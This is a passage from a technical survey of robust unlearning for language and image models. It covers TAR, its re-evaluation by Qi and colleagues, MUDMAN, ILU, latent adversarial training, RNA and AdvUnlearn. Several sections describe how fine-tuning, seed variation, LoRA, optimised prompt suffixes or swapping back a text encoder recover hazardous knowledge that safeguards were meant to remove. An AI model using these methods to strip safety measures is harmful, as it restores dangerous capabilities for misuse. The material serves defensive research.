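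An average over steps can reward this behaviour. Suppose the defender measures the attacker's loss at four points. Losses of 40, 2, 2 and 2 average 11.5, which scores better than a constant loss of 10 even though the attacker has almost recovered. Entropy can't exceed about 11.8 for this vocabulary, so one extreme value can't make up for several low ones. A limit alone isn't enough, because the attacker also recovered when Tamirisa and colleagues capped the prediction loss. With entropy, the defence eventually held at every step of the simulated attacks.

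### What the straight-through approximation leaves out

To update the released weights, the defender needs to know how changing them would change the loss after the attack. For an attack by plain gradient descent, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{\theta}\, \ell_{\mathrm{TR}}(\theta_K) = \Big[\prod_{t=0}^{K-1} \big(\mathbf{I} - \eta\, \mathbf{H}_t\big)\Big]\, \nabla \ell_{\mathrm{TR}}(\theta_K).$$

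Here $\theta_K$ is the model after $K$ steps, $\eta$ is the attacker's learning rate, and $\mathbf{H}_t$ is the Hessian of the attacker's loss at step $t$. Computing this exactly requires storing or recomputing every intermediate model and using second derivatives at every step. With eight billion weights and 64 steps, that would take a great deal of memory or compute.

TAR writes the attack as a displacement, $a(\theta) = \theta + d(\theta)$, and uses the straight-through approximation, which treats $d$ as a constant. The Jacobian of $a$ is then the identity, so the defender applies the gradient from the attacked model directly to the original weights.

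Suppose the attacker runs $K$ steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ on a quadratic loss with curvature $\kappa$. Each step multiplies the distance from the attacker's goal by $1 - \eta\kappa$, so moving the starting point by one unit moves the end point by $(1 - \eta\kappa)^K$ units.

| Attack steps | True derivative, $\eta\kappa = 0.1$ | True derivative, $\eta\kappa = 0.001$ | Approximation |
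|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 64 | 0.001 | 0.94 | 1 |

In the steep direction, 64 attack steps undo almost everything the defender did. For the attacked model to end up 0.1 from the attacker's goal, the defender would have to start it about 85 away, which would probably ruin the model. Under the approximation, a starting distance of 0.1 would survive the attack unchanged.

With a single weight, the error changes only the size of the update, but with many weights it also changes the direction. Suppose that after 64 steps the gradient of $\ell_{\mathrm{TR}}$ is 1 in both a steep and a flat direction. The exact derivative is about $(0.001, 0.94)$, so the defender should put almost all the effort into the flat direction, where the attacker makes slow progress. The straight-through gradient ignores curvature and is $(1, 1)$, so it puts half the effort into the steep direction, where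 the attack will erase it.

Holding the attack fixed is usually valid in a min-max problem when the inner problem is solved exactly, but TAR's attacker stops after 64 steps and uses a different loss.

There are still practical reasons to use the approximation. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, note that Finn and colleagues found no advantage for second derivatives in the original MAML. That result concerned learning new tasks quickly, so it may not carry over to long attacks. Sondej and colleagues also suggest that simulated attacks help for a reason that doesn't depend on an accurate derivative. Ordinary unlearning may only deactivate the parts of a network that hold the knowledge, and gradients can't be used to locate inactive parts. Fine-tuning a copy would reactivate them, so the copy's gradient would show which weights to change in the original.

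One of their failed experiments supports this. They located the unwanted knowledge once, using gradients from the model before any unlearning, and reused those gradients throughout. This worked about as well as simulated attacks at first, but the gradients became outdated as the model changed.

### TAR's results and costs

Tamirisa and colleagues trained a separate model for each WMDP subject. They attacked the biosecurity model in 26 ways and the others in 24, normally for 500 steps. The table gives average accuracy after those attacks, alongside RMU's results.

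| Subject | Original model | RMU before | RMU after | TAR before | TAR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

On biosecurity, the average attack reversed about 86% of the accuracy loss for RMU and 17% for TAR. TAR also did much better than a version of MLAC that Tamirisa and colleagues adapted to language models. MLAC's biosecurity accuracy rose from 31.2% to 50.6% under attack, and its MMLU accuracy had fallen to 49.1% even before the attack.

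TAR greatly reduced the models' general utility. MMLU accuracy fell from 67.3% to 54.7% for the biosecurity model, from 68.2% to 56.5% for chemistry and from 68.2% to 60.7% for cybersecurity, whereas RMU reduced it by less than two points in each case. These scores exclude the MMLU subjects related to the forgotten one, so they don't measure damage to legitimate biology knowledge in the biosecurity model.

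Training used eight A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. With one simulated attack per round, 750 rounds come to 48,000 attack steps, nearly 100 times as many as in one of the test attacks.

Further experiments on biosecurity show what each part of TAR contributed:

| Version | MMLU | Accuracy before attack | Average accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial safeguard only | 59.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% |
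| Simulated attacks only | 62.5% | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| Both, $\lambda_{\mathrm{TR}} = 1$ | 62.5% | 29.3% | 39.9% |
| Both, $\lambda_{\mathrm{TR}} = 4$ | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

Almost all the resistance comes from the simulated attacks. The initial safeguard mainly lowers accuracy before any attack. Raising $\lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}$ from 1 to 4 reduced recovery by less than five points but lowered the MMLU score by almost eight, so the lower value looks better for many uses.

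Without the initial safeguard, attacks lowered accuracy from 47.3% to 35.5%. Most of those attacks trained the model on biology, which should not make it worse at biology unless the training damages it. Tamirisa and colleagues confirm that when accuracy on hazardous questions stayed low after an attack, accuracy on retained subjects was low too. TAR therefore seems to work largely by making the model break when fine-tuned on forget data. This can still protect the public, because a broken model is of little use to an attacker. But it does not show that the knowledge is gone, and an attacker who finds a way to train the model without breaking it may recover that knowledge.

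Tamirisa and colleagues warn that the same fragility could leave legitimate users with a poor model if their data happen to include forget-set material. Their one test with clean data showed no such problem. Fine-tuning the biosecurity model on economics raised its accuracy in that subject from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP accuracy rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. The learning rate in that run was a tenth of the lowest used in the simulated attacks.

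### The re-evaluation of TAR

The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this claim on the released biosecurity model, along with similar claims about RepNoise. They used only the kinds of attack that each defence was supposed to withstand.

They repeated three of the original attacks on TAR with the original code, using five random seeds for each to vary things such as the order of the training examples. The published accuracies fell within the range of their results, but the most successful run of each attack recovered more than 60% accuracy on biosecurity, close to the level before unlearning. Small changes to the training settings made the attacks succeed more reliably.

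A defence that stops only some fine-tuning runs offers little protection, because an attacker can try again and keep the best model. If each run has a one-in-five chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 67% over five independent runs and 89% over ten.

Nguyen and colleagues found that RepNoise's results varied more across random seeds than those of their own method, BECON. After 20 epochs of harmful fine-tuning, the share of harmful answers with RepNoise was 15.7%, 44.4% and 36.9% on the three seeds, while with BECON it was between 24.6% and 27.5%. RepNoise had looked better in their main results because those used only the first seed.

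Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned TAR on its retain set alone. This largely restored its biosecurity accuracy, which means much of the hazardous knowledge must still have been in the weights. With an earlier release, they raised accuracy from about 25% to over 45% without any training, by changing the prompt format and reading the model's full answers.

TAR's resistance seemed to come from instability at the start of fine-tuning. The gradients were so large in the first few steps that the updates probably damaged the model. When Qi and colleagues limited these early updates, the attacker's loss fell smoothly and the hazardous knowledge returned. This fits TAR's own results, where attacks that failed to restore hazardous knowledge also left the model worse at everything else.

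The re-evaluation also found side effects in the updated model, which responded badly to harmless biology questions, lost ability across more tasks than the original tests had covered, and answered some harmful requests that the original Llama model refused.

### The reply, and how to report many attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues responded in a revised paper that their models had been vulnerable to different prompts because the retain set mistakenly contained a large amount of forget material. The weakness disappeared after they cleaned the data and trained new models. Qi and colleagues found the same when they tested the new release themselves.

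They traced the seed problem to a software bug that overrode their choice of seeds, so the test attacks reused data orders from TAR's training. After fixing the bug, they agree that results after 1,000 steps vary from run to run, but maintain that protection is consistent for 500 steps. The revised paper drops the claim of 5,000 steps and averages each test attack over three seeds.

The revision addresses part of the criticism. Five hundred steps is a modest number, since an attacker can easily double it. The new tests also don't cover the more stable training settings that made Qi and colleagues' attacks reliable.

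Average accuracy is a poor summary of these tests too. Of the 26 attacks on the biosecurity model, 20 use the same forget data and differ only in settings such as the optimiser and batch size. If 25 attacks left accuracy at 30% and one raised it to 65%, the average would be 31.3%, but a real attacker would use the one that worked. Tamirisa and colleagues report such weak points in TAR, which is less resistant to LoRA and similar methods.

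### MUDMAN

Sondej and colleagues took a different view of what TAR lacked. They thought that TAR changes too many weights that the rest of the model needs, then spends much of its training repairing the damage. Their method, MUDMAN (meta-unlearning with disruption masking and normalisation), tries to avoid the damage in the first place. It keeps a second copy of the model as the adversary, and each round works as follows:

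1. Compute the retain gradient on the main model, add it to a running average and use that average to improve the main model slightly.
2. Train the adversary for one step on forget data.
3. Compute the gradient of the forget loss on the adversary and scale it to a fixed length.
4. Set this gradient to zero for every weight where its sign differs from that of the averaged retain gradient.
5. Use what remains to update the main model.

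MUDMAN replaces the adversary with a fresh copy of the main model at regular intervals. The main model changes during the attack, whereas TAR finishes a whole attack before each update. Like TAR, MUDMAN applies the adversary's gradient to the main model without differentiating through the attack.

The fourth step is disruption masking. With $g_u$ for the unlearning gradient and $g_r$ for the averaged retain gradient, each weight receives

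$$g = g_u \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[\,g_u\, g_r > 0\,\big],$$

where the last factor is 1 if the two gradients point the same way for that weight and 0 if they don't.

For three weights, suppose $g_u = (0.6, -0.5, 0.2)$ and $g_r = (0.1, 0.4, 0.3)$. A small step against $g_u$ changes the retain loss in proportion to $-(0.06 - 0.20 + 0.06) = 0.08$, so utility falls. The conflict comes from the second weight, where the two gradients have opposite signs. Masking that weight leaves $(0.6, 0, 0.2)$, and the same step now changes the retain loss in proportion to $-0.12$, so utility improves slightly. BLUR's projection also removes conflict between the two gradients, but it compares them as whole vectors and protects the forget loss, whereas MUDMAN compares them weight by weight and protects the retain loss. About half the weights pass MUDMAN's test at any time.

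The guarantee holds only for small steps and only to the extent that the averaged gradient is accurate. A well-trained model has small retain gradients, so their signs on a single batch are partly noise. MUDMAN therefore averages the gradients over many batches.

Fixing the gradient's length counteracts the slowdown late in unlearning, when gradients shrink. Sondej and colleagues made Pythia-14m, a model with 14 million parameters, forget how to write Python and then retrained it on Python. The final prediction loss on the forget set, where higher is better for the defender, was 8.51 with normalisation and 4.80 without it. NPO deliberately shrinks its updates as forgetting proceeds, to prevent collapse. MUDMAN can avoid shrinking its updates because masking and a cap on the retain loss protect the model.

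Sondej and colleagues tested three models, with up to about one billion parameters, on Python and biology. In their tests of prediction loss, they rejected any run that raised the retain loss by more than 0.05. They report that MUDMAN outperforms TAR by 40%. Their version of TAR lacked the initial safeguard and used MUDMAN's single training loop, so they compared the core ideas of the two methods rather than the complete methods.

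Disruption masking accounted for most of MUDMAN's improvement over TAR. Simulated attacks and normalisation clearly helped on the WMDP biosecurity questions, but in some other tests removing one of them made little difference. Both methods simulate an attacker, so MUDMAN's advantage comes mainly from forgetting more for the same loss of utility.

The method worked less well when Sondej and colleagues tried to unlearn a tendency, cruelty, using questions and answers about animal abuse. Masking helped somewhat, but simulated attacks did not. The researchers suggest that such tendencies may be shallower than knowledge or skills.

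Sondej and colleagues' tests also favour the defender. For each method, they used an automatic search over 300 to 800 combinations of settings to find those that best resisted one fixed attack, then used the same attack as the final test. The WMDP attack ran for 240 forward and backward passes with plain gradient descent. An attacker who used Adam or more steps might recover far more. They also tried LoRA attacks but left out the results because they varied so much. They recommend RTT as a further test of whether the knowledge is gone, but did not run it.

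Sondej and colleagues also describe dozens of ideas that failed, including several attempts to shrink the gradients an attacker would use, which is also the aim of BECON's plateau term. These attempts edited activations and weights more directly than BECON does and ran mostly on a tiny model. Their failure therefore doesn't rule out BECON's approach, but it suggests that small relearning gradients are hard to produce by hand.

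### Invariance instead of simulation

Running an attack inside every training step takes a lot of compute. ILU (invariant LLM unlearning) is designed to provide some of the benefit without doing so. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mainly addresses cases where users fine-tune a model for an unrelated purpose and accidentally restore the forgotten knowledge.

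They borrow from invariant risk minimisation, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019 for models that must work in several environments, such as hospitals with different equipment. The method looks for an internal representation on which the same final predictor is the best one in every environment. This is a bilevel problem, because evaluating a representation requires a separate search for the best predictor in each environment. A common shortcut replaces those searches with a penalty on the gradient, which is zero when the predictor is already the best.

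ILU treats each fine-tuning task as an environment and adds this penalty to the standard unlearning objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_f(\theta) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta) + \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big\lVert \nabla_{w}\, \ell_i(w \circ \theta; \mathcal{D}_i)\big|_{w=1} \Big\rVert_2^2.$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_i$ is the data for task $i$, $\ell_i$ is the training loss on that task, and $w$ is a single number that stands for the final predictor. In the original shortcut, $w$ multiplies the model's output scores, so the penalty measures whether making all the predictions more or less confident would reduce the loss.

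For example, suppose a model gives two tokens the scores 2 and 0, which makes the first token 88% likely. If the first token is correct 88% of the time in the fine-tuning data, changing the model's confidence can't lower the loss, and the penalty is zero. If the first token is always correct, more confidence would lower the loss, so the gradient is about −0.24 and the penalty is about 0.06.

This takes far less compute than simulating an attack, but it controls only one direction of change. Fine-tuning can alter billions of weights, and the penalty can be zero while most of them have large gradients. When the fine-tuning data is unrelated to the forbidden knowledge, the penalty also doesn't measure whether that knowledge returns. The case for ILU therefore depends on experiments.

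Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on mathematics problems and news classification. Models unlearned with NPO and RMU both regained much of the knowledge they had forgotten, although neither task involves hazardous biology. The RMU model had forgotten more at the start but regained it faster. Combining ILU with RMU improved robustness by an average of 23% over RMU alone across six fine-tuning tasks, and the models learned the new tasks as well as before.

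Including a single fine-tuning dataset in the penalty helped unlearning withstand fine-tuning on tasks that training had not included. This transfer is valuable because a developer can't predict every use of a released model. Wang and colleagues tried both unrelated data and the forget set as the dataset. Fine-tuning by an attacker who has forget data is harder to resist than fine-tuning on the ordinary tasks in that average.

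### Attacks outside the simulated set

Robustness to longer versions of a simulated attack is the easiest kind to obtain. TAR's training attacks lasted 64 steps, but in one test the attacker's loss stayed high for all 1,000 steps. An LLMU model lost its resistance in fewer than 20. When Tamirisa and colleagues compared simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, longer ones gave longer protection, so a defender can get more resistance by using more computation. The later variation between seeds shows that this protection can still fail unpredictably.

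Different kinds of attack are harder to cover. An early version of TAR was not trained against attacks that combine retain and forget data, and these attacks raised its biosecurity accuracy to 58.7%. Including a similar attack in training cut this to 29.7% and lowered the average over all 26 attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%, so the change also helped against some other attacks. But the defenders found this weakness by testing for it, and they can't fix a released model when someone else finds the next one.

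TAR's protection was also weaker against LoRA, which trains only added matrices, whereas all of TAR's simulated attacks changed every weight in the model. Adding LoRA to the simulated set might help, as adding the combined attacks did, but attackers would still have other options. Qi and colleagues got past TAR without a new kind of attack, using only different seeds and modest changes to the training settings.

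The simulated attackers in MLAC, TAR and MUDMAN all fine-tune the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete standard for open models, because someone who runs a model privately can change its prompts or internal activations, which takes far fewer resources than fine-tuning.

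## Training against perturbed activations and inputs

A defender can also train against changes to a model's prompts and activations. Simulating these changes takes far less computation than simulating a fine-tuning run, because the adversary leaves the weights fixed. If changing an activation has much the same effect as changing a weight, this training might also protect a model against relearning.

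### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains a model while an adversary perturbs its hidden activations. In earlier versions, the adversary only pushed the model away from correct behaviour. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) has the adversary push the model towards a particular output, which for unlearning is the forget text.

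Let $f_\theta$ be the part of the model that computes the activations at a chosen layer, and $g_\theta$ the part that turns them into predictions. The adversary adds a vector $\delta_i$ to the activations for text $i$. Write $p_{ij}(\delta_i)$ for the probability that the disturbed model then gives to the text's $j$-th token. With gradient ascent as the base method, the problem is

$$\min_\theta\; -\sum_{i,j} \log\big(1 - p_{ij}(\delta_i^*)\big) + \ell_r(\theta), \qquad \delta_i^* \in \arg\min_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert_2 \le \epsilon}\; -\sum_j \log p_{ij}(\delta_i).$$

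The adversary makes the forget text as likely as it can with a change of length at most $\epsilon$, and the defender makes the text unlikely despite that change. For a single token the two aims are exact opposites. Over a whole text they differ slightly, because the adversary's loss gives most weight to tokens that are still unlikely and the defender's to tokens that are almost certain. One update goes as follows:

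1. Run a batch of forget text through the model and record the activations.
2. Compute the gradient of the adversary's loss with respect to $\delta_i$ and move $\delta_i$ a short way against it.
3. If $\delta_i$ is now longer than $\epsilon$, shrink it to length $\epsilon$. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times. (This is projected gradient descent.)
4. Hold $\delta_i$ fixed and compute the gradient of the forget loss with respect to the weights.
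5. Compute the retain gradient without any disturbance, update the weights with both gradients and discard $\delta_i$.

Suppose an activation has two entries, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the later layers give a forbidden token the score $s = 3h_1 + 4h_2$ and the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Unlearning has lowered the score to −4 and the probability to 1.8%. The defender's gradient with respect to the score equals this probability, so plain unlearning has almost stopped. An adversary with $\epsilon = 1$ moves the activation by $(0.6, 0.8)$. This raises the score to 1 and the probability to 73%, and the defender's gradient becomes 40 times as large. The defender can now push the score lower, or shrink the factors 3 and 4 so that the later layers respond less to any disturbance.

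Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results from perturbing several layers than from perturbing one, and settled on four evenly spaced layers, each with its own limit on the perturbation. For RMU, they perturbed the activations just before the layer RMU acts on. They chose $\epsilon$ by trying a range of values, and found that LAT is sensitive to both $\epsilon$ and the choice of layers.

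The method takes much less computation than searching for harmful prompts. In the paper's experiments on refusing harmful requests, training with LAT and a similar attack on the token embeddings took about nine times as much computation as ordinary refusal training. R2D2, which trains against optimised text suffixes, took more than 6,500 times as much as ordinary refusal training and gave no better protection on most measures.

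### Resistance to prompts and to fine-tuning

To test resistance to prompts, Sheshadri and colleagues made Llama-2-7B-chat forget the Harry Potter books. Their base method, WHP-C, trains the model on a version of the books with the distinctive details replaced, and trains it away from the original text. The table shows Familiarity, which measures how well a model continues Harry Potter text, under four methods of extracting the knowledge.

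| Model | MMLU | Spanish | Jailbreak prompt | Summary in prompt | Excerpt in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.467 | 0.683 | 0.463 | 0.575 | 0.705 |
| WHP-C | 0.456 | 0.038 | 0.066 | 0.116 | 0.032 |
| WHP-C + LAT | 0.439 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.039 | 0.028 |

LAT lowered every Familiarity score, but WHP-C had already achieved most of the reduction. LAT helped most when the prompt contained a summary of the books. It also reduced MMLU accuracy by 1.7 points.

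The fine-tuning test used Zephyr-7B and the WMDP forget sets. The attacker drew two examples from the relevant forget set, trained on that one batch 20 times, and kept the best result from three checkpoints. These are the average accuracies after the attack over three runs:

| Method | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no attack | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 63.0% | 42.2% |
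| Gradient ascent + LAT | 55.4% | 40.0% |
| RMU | 50.3% | 35.0% |
| RMU + LAT | 43.0% | 31.0% |

Without LAT, the attack closed an average of 74.7% of the gap to the original model, compared with 59.9% with LAT. Since the attack used only two passages, much of the knowledge must still have been in the weights in both cases.

Part of that difference comes from a lower starting point. On cybersecurity, the attack raised RMU from 28.4% to 35.0% and RMU + LAT from 24.4% to 31.0%, a gain of 6.6 points in both cases. The runs also varied widely, with standard errors of about six and seven points for RMU on biosecurity, as large as the difference between the methods. LAT therefore gives a modest benefit against a tiny attack, and Sheshadri and colleagues see much room for improvement.

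### Latent adversarial unlearning

Latent adversarial unlearning (LAU) started from prompt-based attacks. In *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2024) optimised prompt suffixes that made unlearned models answer questions about people they were supposed to have forgotten. Suffixes developed on the original model worked nearly as well as those developed on the unlearned one, so an attacker can develop them without access to the unlearned model. Yuan and colleagues report that the attack recovered knowledge in 55.2% of questions. This figure probably includes answers the model already gave without a suffix, because the largest rise in score was about 15 points.

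Training against every possible suffix would be very slow. Yuan and colleagues reasoned that any harmful prompt must act by changing the activations, so they trained against changed activations directly:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_f}\Big[\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \kappa} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary prediction loss and $\kappa$ limits the length of the change. The inner problem is the same as in targeted LAT. In most experiments, the adversary took six gradient steps at layer 4. Adding this adversary to gradient ascent gives AdvGA, and adding it to NPO gives AdvNPO. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on RWKU, a benchmark of facts about real people. The scores measure overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 100.

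| Method | Forgotten facts | Hand-written adversarial questions | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.9 | 74.7 | 87.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 68.5 | 79.8 |
| AdvGA | 57.2 | 60.5 | 74.0 |
| NPO | 40.3 | 35.3 | 75.1 |
| AdvNPO | 15.5 | 12.0 | 63.3 |

The forgotten-facts average includes the adversarial questions. AdvNPO forgot far more than NPO but also lost 12 more points on neighbouring facts, while general abilities changed little. A longer or stronger run of plain NPO might have produced a similar trade-off, and ruling this out would require a comparison at equal forgetting. AdvNPO did resist suffixes better, as they raised its score only about half as much as those of models trained without the adversary.

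Perturbing early layers worked best, perturbing late layers made almost no difference, and perturbing the token embeddings didn't help. More inner steps helped at first and then made the forgetting worse. Even with no inner steps, when $\delta$ was a small random vector, the model forgot more than with the plain method, so some of the benefit comes from noise rather than from the search for the worst case.

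*AGT^AO* (2026) uses a similar min-max problem on the activations but adds the adversary only in a second phase of training, on the grounds that unlearning is unstable even without it.

Prompt attacks can also fail even if the model has not forgotten the targeted knowledge. According to *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, RMU makes it hard for an attacker to work out which changes to a prompt would help. An optimised suffix may then fail to elicit knowledge that a fine-tuning attack would easily restore.

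### Random noise on the retain set

Random Noise Augmentation (RNA) protects the retained knowledge rather than the forgetting, and uses no adversary. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* introduces it to remedy the sensitivity to keywords that RMU and other methods share. In the paper's test of this sensitivity, replacing a wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2" lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B after Adaptive RMU from 56.7% to 43.3%.

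RNA adds Gaussian noise to the original model's activations for retain text and trains the unlearned model to match the noisy version. With RMU's retain loss, the target becomes $M_{\mathrm{ref}} + \delta$, with a fresh random $\delta$ at each step. When applied with Adaptive RMU, RNA raised accuracy on the altered questions to 56.6%, while WMDP accuracy rose by only 1.4 points. RNA helped less with one version of NPO, raising accuracy on the altered questions from 43.2% to 46.3%.

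The theory behind RNA promises less than these results might suggest. Let $\eta$ be the variance of the disturbance that a hazardous term causes, $\nu$ the variance of the added noise, and $\mathbf{g}_{\mathrm{per}}$ and $\mathbf{g}$ the loss gradients with and without the term. The probability that the RNA model's loss does not rise when the term appears is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left[\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\nu}}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert \mathbf{g}_{\mathrm{per}} \rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{g} \rVert}\right)^{-1}\right].$$

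With equal variances and equal gradients, this is about 0.35, and it cannot exceed one half. The derivation also assumes that training leaves the model's own activations noisy. If the noise enters at the layer where RMU measures its squared distance, the average gradient is the same as without noise, because $\delta$ averages to zero. Any benefit must then come from the randomness of individual updates.

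In fine-tuning on 5 to 1,000 forget examples, models unlearned with RNA appeared to relearn faster than models unlearned without it. The researchers suggest that a smoother loss gives the attacker a clearer gradient. In the same tests, fine-tuning on cybersecurity text alone also restored biology knowledge, and vice versa, which is further evidence that unlearning had hidden both kinds of knowledge.

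### AdvUnlearn and adversarial prompts for image generators

In image generators, the adversary can work on the prompt itself. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, and a second network, the UNet, uses them to predict the noise at each step. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, pose unlearning of a concept $c_e$ as the bilevel problem

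$$\min_\theta\; \ell_u(\theta, c^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c^* \in \arg\min_{\lVert c' - c_e \rVert_0 \le \epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \varepsilon_\theta(x_t \mid c') - \varepsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t \mid c_e) \rVert_2^2\big].$$

Here $\varepsilon_\theta(x_t \mid c')$ is the noise that the unlearned model predicts in the partly formed image $x_t$ under prompt $c'$, and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original model's prediction. The adversary changes at most $\epsilon$ tokens to find a prompt that makes the unlearned model behave as the original did when prompted with the forbidden concept. The defender then unlearns the concept under that prompt. In practice, the adversary adjusts one extra token at the front of the prompt for 30 gradient steps.

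The base method is ESD, which steers the model's noise predictions away from the concept. The table gives results for removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Attack success is measured with a prompt attack not used in training, and a lower FID means ordinary images look more realistic.

| Method | Part trained | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | UNet | 73.24% | 18.18 |
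| ESD + adversary | UNet | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| ESD + adversary + retain loss (AdvUnlearn) | UNet | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

Adversarial training alone made the model more robust but its images much worse. Adding a retain loss on 243 harmless prompts restored image quality but lost most of the added robustness. Zhang and colleagues avoided this loss by moving the training to the text encoder. ESD applied to the text encoder without adversarial training had the lowest attack success rate, but only because it ruined the images.

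Using one attack step instead of 30 cut the time per update from 79 to 12 seconds but raised attack success to 28.87%. An attack that can choose any embedding, not just those of real words, succeeded more often than the prompt attack. Its success rate was 39% for nudity and 36% for images of churches, compared with 6% for the prompt attack on churches.

The trained text encoder also works in other models. It lowered attack success from 96% to 16% in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 90% to 61% in DreamShaper, a less similar model. But if a defender releases the weights, an attacker can swap the original text encoder back in and undo the unlearning without any training, because the UNet is unchanged.

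Stronger protection against altered inputs can also move a model further from the retrained model it should match. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) measures residual knowledge, the ratio of how readily an unlearned model recognises slightly altered forget examples to how readily a retrained model does. The ideal ratio is 1. The paper's method, RURK, penalises the model for recognising altered examples within a distance $\tau$ of the originals. If training includes suitable noise, a theorem bounds how far the resulting model can differ statistically from a retrained one, but the bound loosens as $\tau$ increases.

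### Can an activation change stand in for a weight change?

A linear layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$. If an attacker adds $D$ to $W$, the output shifts by $Dx$. For a single input, the attacker can produce any shift $\delta$ that a latent adversary could, by choosing $D = \delta x^\top / \lVert x \rVert^2$.

With many inputs, the weight attacker has less freedom than a latent adversary, because the same $D$ determines the shift for every input. For example, with inputs $x_1 = (1, 0)$, $x_2 = (0, 1)$ and $x_3 = (1, 1)$, if $D$ raises the output by 1 for each of the first two, it must raise the output for $x_3$ by 2. A latent adversary chooses a separate shift for each input, so it could raise the first two outputs and lower the third.

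This extra freedom gives the defender a real guarantee. Suppose no input is longer than $R$, and measure $D$ by its largest singular value, which is the most it can stretch any input. Then

$$\max_{\lVert D \rVert \le \epsilon/R}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_f(Wx_i + Dx_i) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\, \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \epsilon} \ell_f(Wx_i + \delta_i),$$

because every shift $Dx_i$ has a length of at most $\epsilon$ and is therefore open to the latent adversary too. A model that keeps the right-hand side low also resists every weight change of that size in that layer. Training only approximates this, since a few gradient steps may miss the worst shift.

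The same freedom can make the latent adversary unrealistically strong. It optimises each $\delta_i$ using the correct answer, so it can write that answer into the activations even if the model no longer stores it. Training then has to stop the later layers from outputting an answer that the perturbation supplied. This is a different task from forgetting, and may account for some of the damage to neighbouring facts in AdvNPO.

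Because the inputs are linked, a fine-tuning attacker who trains only on $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the example also shifts $x_3$. This is how training on some forgotten facts can bring back others. The attack that restored an RMU model's biology knowledge by removing one direction per layer also made a linear change shared across inputs. A latent adversary could imitate a simple case of this by using one $\delta$ for all inputs, which amounts to changing the layer's bias. Sheshadri and colleagues propose such universal attacks as future work.

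As with SAM, the guarantee covers only weight changes that are small compared with those in real fine-tuning. If $R = 10$ and $\epsilon = 1$, it covers changes up to 0.1. In a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, three steps of Adam in the same direction at a learning rate of 0.00001 could exceed that.

Training against perturbed activations covers only weight changes that affect the activations at the perturbed layer. Suppose the activation entry $b = 10$ still encodes a forbidden answer, but unlearning has set its weight in the answer's score to 0. Perturbing $b$ then doesn't change the score, however large the perturbation, but an attacker who fine-tunes the weight from 0 to 0.5 raises the score by 5. Perturbing several layers leaves fewer such gaps, but the weights after the last perturbed layer stay uncovered.

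Tests on other defences show a similar split between attacks on activations and fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested circuit breaking, which trains a model to disrupt its own activations on harmful text. Combined with LAT, it resisted attacks on activations about as well as a model that had not been trained on the hazardous material. It did better than that model on multiple-choice questions and worse on questions without answer options. But circuit breaking quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless Wikipedia text.

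Training against weight changes doesn't necessarily protect a model from adversarial prompts. Training with SAM did help, but Tamirisa and colleagues say that TAR does not explicitly train for robustness to such prompts. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) treats jailbreaks and relearning as separate attacks, and represents only relearning as a change to the weights.

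## Restricting which weights and directions carry the forgetting

Training against a simulated attacker protects a model only insofar as the simulation resembles real attacks. Some methods instead restrict the unlearning update, trying to place the forgetting in weights or directions that fine-tuning restores slowly. Because they don't simulate an attack during training, most of them need little more computation than ordinary unlearning.

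### Distance from the original weights

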